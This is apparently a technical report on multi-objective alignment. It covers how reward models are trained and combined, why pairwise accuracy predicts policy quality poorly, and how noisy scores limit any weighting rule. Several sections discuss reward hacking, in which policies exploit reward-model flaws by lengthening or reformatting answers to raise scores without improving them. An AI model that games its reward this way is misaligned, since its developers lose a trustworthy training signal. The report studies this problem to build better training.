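# Reward model quality as a limit on multi-objective alignment

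## Training a language model on several learned rewards

Developers usually want a chat assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, but these aims conflict often enough to matter. For example, the most complete answer to a question about poisons is not the safest one. Multi-objective alignment is the part of language-model training that deals with such conflicts. In its standard form, developers choose a few qualities to improve, called objectives, and train a reward model for each. A reward model is usually a language model altered to return a number for a given prompt and response. A rule then combines the numbers into the signal that trains the assistant.

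The approach extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works the same way with a single score.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a model that developers have trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good responses, so it already writes passable answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give two reasons for training it further with human feedback. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask them to mark the better one.

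Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred by an annotator. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

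Only the difference between scores appears in the formula, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and two reward models trained separately have no common zero. A one-point lead corresponds to 73% agreement among annotators, which measures how predictably they choose, not how much better the response is. If annotators apply a harmlessness guideline more consistently than a helpfulness guideline, the harmlessness scores will spread wider for the same real differences in quality. This hardly matters with one reward model, but when two scores are added together, it is one reason an objective's influence on training can differ from its assigned weight.

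The last step trains the language model itself, which the field calls the policy: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: take each response's starting probability, multiply it by exp(score/τ), and rescale so that everything sums to one. With τ at 0.5, one extra point of score makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. It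 does so whether the point reflects the response's true value, meaning how good it really is on the objective, or a mistake by the reward model. Researchers speak of overoptimization when training has gone past the point where higher scores still mean better responses.

### Several scores and one number

With several objectives, each response gets a list of scores, the reward vector. The commonest way to train on it is scalarization, which turns the list into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

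R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

The weights are not negative and add up to one. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers it is safe to take at once. Response A gives a high figure and nothing else, response B gives the ordinary limit with a warning, and response C declines to answer and suggests asking a pharmacist. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum, weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Sum, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.2 / 0.8 |
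|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: figure only | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| B: limit and warning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | **0.65** | 0.68 |
| C: declines | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.50 | **0.74** |

Each response wins somewhere. B comes first whenever the weight on helpfulness lies between about 0.29 and 0.63.

None of the three responses beats another on both objectives, so all of them lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. A fourth response with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 would not be on the front, because B scores higher on both objectives. The same idea applies to policies, using their average scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, point out that a policy which maximizes a weighted sum with every weight above zero always lies on the front. If another policy scored higher on one objective and no lower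 on the others, its weighted sum would be higher, so the first policy would not have maximized the sum.

The weighted sum can still miss a compromise that a person might want. If B's scores drop to 0.4 and 0.5, either A or C has a higher sum than B at every weighting. A policy that chooses between A and C with equal probability averages 0.5 and 0.55, which is better than B on both objectives. But a user with a headache would surely prefer to get the guarded answer every time than an even chance of a reckless answer or a refusal. This problem comes from the rule for combining the scores, and it can occur even when every score is correct.

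If the only change to the table is that the harmlessness model gives A 0.5 instead of the true value of 0.2, the model still ranks the three responses correctly for harmlessness, with A lowest and C highest. But at equal weights A now totals 0.70 and B totals 0.65, so training will favor the reckless answer. This time the rule works as its designers intended, and the problem comes from the error in A's harmlessness score.

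### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is unusually well documented. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a separate reward model for each because a single model has difficulty scoring both well.

The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the reference judgments. On Meta's held-out comparisons, the safety model reached 64.5% for safety and the helpfulness model reached 63.2% for helpfulness, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was much higher where annotators had marked one response as significantly better (94.3% for safety and 80.7% for helpfulness) than where they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure (about 55% for both). Meta argued that the clear cases matter most, which is reasonable, but a policy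 that keeps improving will produce more and more pairs that are hard to tell apart.

Meta's rule used one of the two scores for each response instead of adding them. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the responses that the safety model flagged on Meta's test set were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. If the safety model missed an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, the response would receive its helpfulness score alone, and the rule had no other way to catch the error. The miss rate on ordinary prompts may well differ from the rate on a safety test set.

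DeepSeek used a related arrangement in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of human annotators, and a safety reward model on responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", drawn from 106,000 prompts. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and responses to it received only the matching reward, so the two rewards never had to be traded off within a single response. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through behavior that defeats the reward's purpose.

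### Scoring responses against each other

Some algorithm has to turn scores into updates of the policy. Early systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

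advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four responses with scores of 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.25, so the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Training makes the responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, more strongly the further the advantage lies from zero. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, shrinks the outer advantages to about 1.2, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.)

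GRPO suits scores whose zero is arbitrary because it uses only how each score compares with the others in its group. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Four scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A gap of 0.02, which could easily be noise in the reward model, then pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 0.7 did before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, describes the same bias for questions that a model answers almost always correctly or almost always wrongly.

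Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, applied GRPO to an equally weighted combination of four scores, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, with four responses per group. They argue that an imperfect reward is good enough if it preserves the order of the responses. That is plausible if the combined reward preserves the order, but it is not enough for each score to do so on its own objective. In the painkiller example, the harmlessness ranking stayed intact and the total still put A above B. The smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, but the reward model that supplied the training signal also graded the answers, so the test shows that the policy learned to score higher, not whether its answers became safer.

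### The families of method

Weighted-sum training is the baseline for other methods. It uses one set of weights to compute R, then runs the pipeline above. A developer who wants to offer a different balance of rewards has to train another model, which quickly becomes expensive.

Constrained training treats some objectives as limits. For example, the policy might maximize helpfulness while keeping average harm below a ceiling. A common way to enforce the ceiling is to add a penalty and increase its weight whenever the policy's average harm exceeds the ceiling. *MAVIS* (2025) describes a variant called MOPO, which maximizes one objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold that adapts during training.

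Another family of methods trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters. In Rewarded Soups, the best-known version, the weights on the objectives set each model's share of the average, so changing the balance requires no new training. The models must share an architecture and a starting point, and according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the gains from merging are less reliable on large language models.

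A single policy can also take the weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and vary them during training, so one model covers the whole range of trade-offs. The choice of training weights affects the result. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness against helpfulness but collapsed the Pareto front for humor against helpfulness.

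Finally, the objectives can be combined while the model generates text. Multi-Objective Decoding runs all the single-objective models at each step and mixes their probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment). PARM, surveyed in *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), steers a base model whose parameters stay fixed, using a reward model that takes the user's weights as input.

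Another common way to combine specialists in recent large models is distillation. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the stage that had mixed different kinds of reinforcement learning in one run and trained separate specialists with GRPO. A single student model then wrote its own responses, and training pulled its token probabilities toward those of more than ten teachers, each with its own weight. DeepSeek also replaced conventional scalar reward models with a model that judges against written criteria. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists by the same general method. Distillation avoids adding rewards together, but it still depends on the rewards used to train the specialists. If a specialist has learned to exploit a faulty score, the student learns from a teacher that exploits it.

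The methods differ in how much computation they need and in how easily a user can change the balance afterwards, but they all take the reward scores as given. Even the Pareto front, as Lee and colleagues use it, consists of average rewards, so a policy on the front can actually be worse than one that appears to fall short of it. This leaves open what happens when the scores are wrong, when a value has no score, or when people disagree about what the score should be.

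## What makes a reward model good enough to train on

Four properties of a reward model matter for training. The first is that it ranks responses correctly. Developers usually sum up a reward model's quality as its pairwise accuracy, which measures only this property. A good reward model also spreads out its scores for the responses the policy writes, because the policy learns little if they all score about the same. Its scores stay meaningful for prompts and responses unlike those in its training data, and they do not depend on irrelevant cues, such as length or the number of bullet points.

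A model can have one of these properties without another. Suppose a harmlessness model gives the three painkiller answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but the scores are so close that a policy would learn very little from them. A model can also spread its scores widely and still be inaccurate. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several policies against four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B spread its scores the most for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, with 65.4 on the benchmark RewardBench against 90.9 for the best of the four, and the higher scores did not turn into better responses.

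A reward model's accuracy on familiar responses is a poor predictor of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. It correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset, but only 59% of pairs that the policy had written. The gap can widen during training because the policy keeps changing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models in two uses, PPO training and best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. Three of the models did about equally well at selection, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking under PPO. Unlike selection, training changes the policy to favor whatever scores well, including kinds of response that are new to the reward model.

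A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still respond to irrelevant cues. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted the headings, bold type and list markers from 18,537 responses and changed nothing else. The reward model's scores fell by 0.49 standard deviations on average. Deleting only the headings and bold type lowered scores by 0.17, and deleting only the list markers lowered them by 0.03, so separate tests would have missed more than half of the effect. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same policy. Training against the smallest model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while length stayed much more stable with the largest. A higher RewardBench score did not always give a better policy, and a reward model's vulnerability to hacking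 mattered more.

### Early evidence against relying on accuracy

Two studies in 2024 tested directly whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one training set. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured what share of the achievable improvement a policy kept when it optimized the imperfect version instead of the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO.

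Accuracy predicted results even less well within individual categories of prompt, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check objectives one by one. On math prompts, the correlation between accuracy and results was 0.61 with best-of-n selection but 0.15 with PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO results on chat prompts (0.61) better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.35). Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO, which is plausible because training on each type updates the same policy.

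They also worked out what accuracy ought to imply if a score were simply the true value plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let ρ be the reward model's reliability, meaning the correlation between its scores and the true value over the policy's responses. For normal distributions, the relation has a standard form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

When selection favors higher scores, each extra point of score then brings ρ² points of true value on average, where ρ is the reward model's reliability. At 66% accuracy, reliability is 0.48, so 23% of a gain in score reflects a gain in true value. That share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. The 64.5% accuracy that Meta reported for Llama 2's safety reward model would mean a reliability of 0.44, but this estimate is probably too low, because annotators' own inconsistency lowers measured accuracy.

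The experiments only partly followed this curve. Reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under heavy optimization. True value hardly fell as selection grew stronger when measured against one stand-in for the truth, but it fell for nearly every reward model when measured against another. Independent noise cannot explain the difference. If a reward model's errors favor a particular kind of response, optimization will produce more of that kind, and overall accuracy does not show whether the errors follow such a pattern.

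Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, came closer to the multi-objective case by training separate reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions. They used versions of each with different amounts of training, whose accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained small T5 language models against these reward models with PPO. For all three qualities, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

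This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three other reward models graded the policies, and their accuracy was only 70% to 78%, so a policy could come out ahead by sharing their mistakes. Chen and colleagues also picked the top result from many combinations of reward model and training time, which favors lucky runs. Even the most accurate relevance model was wrong about three pairs in ten, so the study shows little about what a highly accurate model would do. Differences in how much the reward models' scores varied may be a better explanation. For relevance and completeness, the model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate model, but for factuality its scores varied less.

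### How accurate scores can lead to slow learning

Razin and colleagues explained why the spread of scores matters. They define the reward variance for a prompt x as the variance of the scores over responses y that the policy would write:

Var[r(x, y)] = average of (r(x, y) − mean score)²

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order.

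In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, updates depend on how far each response's score is from the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, is close to zero, and the objective is flat around the starting policy. The policy then barely changes, even if the reward model ranks every response perfectly.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on training time. Let t be the time until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by a fixed amount, by any measure, including the true value. Then

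t = Ω( V^(−1/3) )

where V is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The symbol Ω means that t grows at least this fast as V shrinks, apart from factors such as the size of the desired rise, the KL penalty, the length of responses and the network itself. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. A small gradient at the start would not prove this by itself, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so it cannot. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

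It shows that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) partly fills this gap for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, by proving that the expected improvement per update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But that improvement is measured by the reward model's own score, so it helps only if the score reflects qualities we want.

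Two further theorems, one about accuracy and one about the choice of policy, assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. The first shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make the true value rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it rise quickly. The inaccurate model scores a single excellent response far above everything else and misranks nearly all the other pairs of responses. Both models are extreme constructions, but they show that accuracy alone does not guarantee that the true value will rise quickly.

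The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. If y and y′ are both excellent responses, one reward model might give a high score only to y and another only to y′. A policy that sometimes writes y but almost never writes y′ will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The second model works better for a policy that sometimes writes y′ but almost never writes y. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't capture this difference.

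To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy and treated the scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its exact ranking but squeezed the scores together. They normalized all the scores to the same scale.

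| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned models did better than even the unsqueezed true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation should not be taken as a general rule, because it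 comes from a handful of reward models, including the squeezed one, which was perfectly accurate but deliberately given low variance. With longer training, the gains from the learned models leveled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. High reward variance therefore helps most at the start, and accuracy matters more as training continues.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments. When the variance is low, sampling noise can obscure the signal in the gradient, and multiplication enlarges both. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also enlarges both.

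*EditScore* (2025) found the same effect in image editing. It compared two reward models trained on the same data, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version was slightly less accurate but had more variable scores, and it produced the better policy according to both labelers. The difference was only about 1%, so the result adds modest support at most.

### Estimating the effect of a reward model before training

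A formula in Wang and colleagues helps to connect the four properties. Take any measurable feature f of a response, such as its length. Early in training, the average of f changes approximately as follows:

change in average f ≈ κ × Cov(f, r)

Here Cov(f, r) is the covariance between the feature and the score over the policy's responses to the same prompt, and κ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. If f is length, the covariance shows how strongly training will push the policy toward longer responses. If f is the true value, the covariance equals reliability × the standard deviation of the scores × the standard deviation of the true value, so training barely improves the true value when either reliability or spread is near zero. This is only a first approximation. Applied to the figures in the table, with reliability estimated from accuracy as above, it wrongly predicts that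 the true reward would beat every learned model from the start.

Wang and colleagues used the formula to forecast the effects of changing a reward model. They altered how much reward a model gave for headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and finalized their forecasts before starting 54 training runs from six starting policies. They excluded two of the eight altered models because responses grew uncontrollably long. For the other six, the forecasts agreed across starting policies on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts for these six models also explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps. On three ordinary upgrades of the reward model, the same method explained 66%.

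Forecasts of true quality stopped being accurate sooner. The researchers measured the gap between the reward model's scores and those of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the altered models almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, although it held for the ordinary upgrades. A developer can compare candidate reward models with little compute on samples from the current policy, but should repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

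Some scoring errors do no damage, which is another reason accuracy predicts so poorly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group as Razin's paper, considers a policy that often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes the best one. The best response has a true value of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. Even with correct scores, the mediocre response gains probability faster at first because the policy writes it more often, and training can then stall for a very long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 prevents this stall. Errors also usually make little difference on responses the policy almost never writes, or among responses that score below average. The familiar harmful error is giving a bad response a high score.

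A policy can also get trapped when a reward combines several objectives. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two constraints that a program could check exactly, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half a point for each could teach the policy only the easier one, while giving a point only for meeting both could teach it both. The checks were all correct, so the failure to learn both constraints came from adding the scores.

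They then designed versions of accuracy that ignore errors likely to be harmless, and tested them with 13 reward models on four policies. The new measures usually predicted the rise in true value better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. These results largely confirm the doubts raised in 2024. They also replace the idea that moderate accuracy is best with the more useful idea that a reward model's quality depends on which errors it makes on the responses a particular policy is likely to write.

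### RewardBench 2 and uneven quality

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the most informative public comparison of reward models by type of task. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good model scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap between the two groups larger than the differences among the right answers. Unlike plain accuracy, this tests the spacing of scores as well as their order.

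The table gives results from the 2025 paper for two trained reward models and two general language models acting as judges.

| Domain | What deserves the highest score | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM 70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | Answer that obeys an exact constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
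| Math | Correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | Suitable refusal or compliance | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
| Focus | Answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Ties | Any of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 have the same average score, but INF-ORM is about seven points better on safety and Claude is almost nine points better on factuality. A developer who wanted both harmlessness and honesty would get quite different errors depending on which one they used. Some domains are harder than others, so a model's scores of 96 on safety and 42 on instruction following aren't directly comparable. But 42 is not far above guessing, and a policy is unlikely to learn precise instruction following from a reward model that scores this low.

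Some of the unevenness comes from how developers build reward models. In controlled training runs, Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork preference dataset helped most with focus and safety, while Tulu was better for factuality. For math, the starting language model mattered most. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat Llama-based ones ten times as large.

Newer work shows that improving a reward model in most domains can make it much worse in another. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for repeatedly adapting model judges to new preference data. With judges based on Qwen3, it beat both comparison methods in all five domains other than safety. On safety, accuracy fell after adaptation from 81% to 50% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81% to 57% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The training data had no specific safety objective. Models can still improve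 on the benchmark as a whole, which is marked as not saturated in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, an undated database page covering 188 models.

Benchmark scores predict well how reward models perform at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 candidate answers per prompt on seven tests, including math, coding and factual questions. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on these tests.

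In reinforcement learning, a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better policy. PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tests. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. These had started from a different model than the policy had, such as Llama Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO.

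The shared-lineage effect suggests that reward models may be unreliable on unfamiliar responses. The best-of-n candidates came from the same Tulu policy, and reward models from other lineages chose among them well enough, so the problem probably begins when training moves the policy away from its starting point. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe of a top reward model on their own base model instead of downloading the finished one. This advice matters more with several objectives, because the best public reward models for safety, factuality and style will often come from different lineages.

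Calibration, meaning how well the probabilities implied by a reward model's scores match actual frequencies, was a poor predictor of trained performance in the earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues. Its correlation with results was 0.17 for best-of-n selection and 0.06 for PPO. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, but the link is imperfect and varies by domain.

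### Many attributes from one model

One reward model can score many objectives at once, which avoids training and running a separate model for each. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which rates a response on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its backbone is an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and the backbone's parameters stay fixed. The backbone turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers that summarizes the text, and a single linear layer computes each rating as a different weighted sum of those numbers. The developers fitted this layer to human and AI ratings from eight datasets. Attributes with few labels can also benefit from features the backbone learned elsewhere.

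A second small network, the gate, then uses the prompt to give each attribute a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to one. Safety can then count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and for less when a user asks for help with algebra. The developers trained the gate on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Because every attribute draws on the same summary, one quality can leak into the score for another. If raters tended to give long answers high marks for helpfulness, correctness and honesty alike, the linear layer will learn to use signs of length in all three. Most of ArmoRM's attributes did in fact correlate strongly with verbosity. The gate cannot cancel the bias, since its weights cannot be negative. The developers therefore corrected each attribute before combining them:

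corrected rᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. If they had used ordinary correlation instead, λᵢ would be Cov(rᵢ, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity). For example, if both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, λᵢ is 0.6, and each extra point of verbosity lowers the corrected attribute score by 0.6 points.

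The correction is sensible but limited. It removes the correlation only on average over UltraFeedback, so the correlation can return on responses from a policy in training. It also takes away credit that some longer answers deserve, such as a full explanation of a complicated tax question. It does not address leakage between other attributes, such as from helpfulness into correctness.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM scored higher than the Bradley–Terry model on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat prompts (76.8 against 65.1), but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). The comparison does not separate the effect of the verbosity correction from that of the gate.

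ArmoRM also supplied the "true value" in the main experiments of both Razin's and Shang's groups, so any bias left in it carried over into the scores they treated as true. Both groups found similar patterns when they repeated their tests with a different reward model supplying those scores, which makes their main conclusions more reliable.

Later measurements suggest that attributes overlap for reasons beyond length. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models, to compare the internal directions that correspond to four qualities. The cosines between these directions (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in a Skywork reward model that outputs only one score. In tests for specific biases, ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident and heavily formatted answers while Skywork gave them lower scores,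 but this is weak evidence because each bias was tested on only two pairs of responses.

Some overlap between attribute scores is legitimate, because correct answers usually are more helpful. But if two attributes have nearly the same direction, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes which response scores highest, and adding them together mostly counts the same quality twice.

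## Whether better weighting can make up for poor reward models

Suppose a developer has a good reward model for helpfulness and a poor one for honesty. Improving the poor one means collecting new judgments and retraining it, while changing its weight takes a moment. Much research on multi-objective alignment is about choosing and applying weights, so it matters how much a better choice of weights can help when the scores are wrong.

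The case for doubting that it can achieve much has three premises:

1. What training teaches the policy about a value comes only from that value's score.
2. Every learned score departs from the true value to some degree.
3. Weights, constraints and stated preferences decide which scores to favor. They add no knowledge of the values behind the scores.

If all three hold, the quality of the scores limits the trade-offs that any combining rule can reach. A rule can't rank the better of two responses higher if both have the same scores.

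The first premise needs a small qualification. The starting model already has some knowledge of what an honest or harmless answer looks like, and the KL penalty helps preserve it, but the scores are what push the model away from that starting point. The second premise is hardly controversial. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, starts from the observation that limited and noisy preference data produce imperfect reward models.

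The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an economist's version of it. Training can lead a model that estimates whether answers are acceptable to give nearly the same score to two groups of answers, one mostly acceptable and the other mostly not. No threshold or weight applied afterwards can then separate the two groups. Gans's theorem concerns predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, but the point also applies to combining reward models, because a combining rule uses only their scores.

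### Two values and one noisy score

The following example is this report's own, not an experimental result. Two true values, A and B, vary independently across a policy's responses, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A's score is exact. B's score is B plus independent noise with variance 3, so its reliability is 0.5. This corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 67%, slightly better than Meta measured for either of Llama 2's reward models.

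For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and a rule picks the one with the highest weighted sum. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, and this number is the selection strength. The table gives the chosen response's average true value on each objective, where an average response has a value of 0.

| Scores and weights | True A | True B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
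| Both scores exact, equal weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| B noisy, equal weights on the raw scores | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| B noisy, equal weights on standardized scores | 1.25 | 0.62 | 1.87 |
| B noisy, weights that maximize the expected sum | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.97 |

The noise doubles the standard deviation of B's score, so with equal raw weights B's score determines most of the choices, and most of that score is noise. Standardizing, which divides each score by its standard deviation, keeps B's score from dominating. The weights that maximize the expected sum count each raw point of B's score as only a quarter of a point. They recover 43% of the loss caused by the noise, and no other weighting recovers more.

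The general result takes only a few steps. Let u_A and u_B be the weights on the standardized scores, scaled so that their squares add up to one, which doesn't affect which response wins. The combined score then has a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's combined score averages s, the selection strength. The winner's standardized score for a value averages s times that value's weight. Each unit of standardized score brings ρ units of true value, where ρ is the reliability. So

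gain in A = s × ρ_A × u_A  and  gain in B = s × ρ_B × u_B

and because the squared weights add up to one,

(gain in A / sρ_A)² + (gain in B / sρ_B)² = 1

Changing the weights moves the policy along an ellipse. Its half-axis for each objective is the selection strength times the reliability of that objective's score, which gives 1.77 for A and 0.88 for B. If both scores were exact, the ellipse would be a circle with a radius of 1.77. Only stronger selection or a more reliable score makes the ellipse bigger.

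A noisy score for one value also reduces the gain on the other. A developer who requires equal gains gets 0.79 on each, so A loses more than a third of its gain even though its score is perfect. This happens because the rule can pick only one of 16 responses, and when noise in B's score decides the pick, that pick can't be used to improve A.

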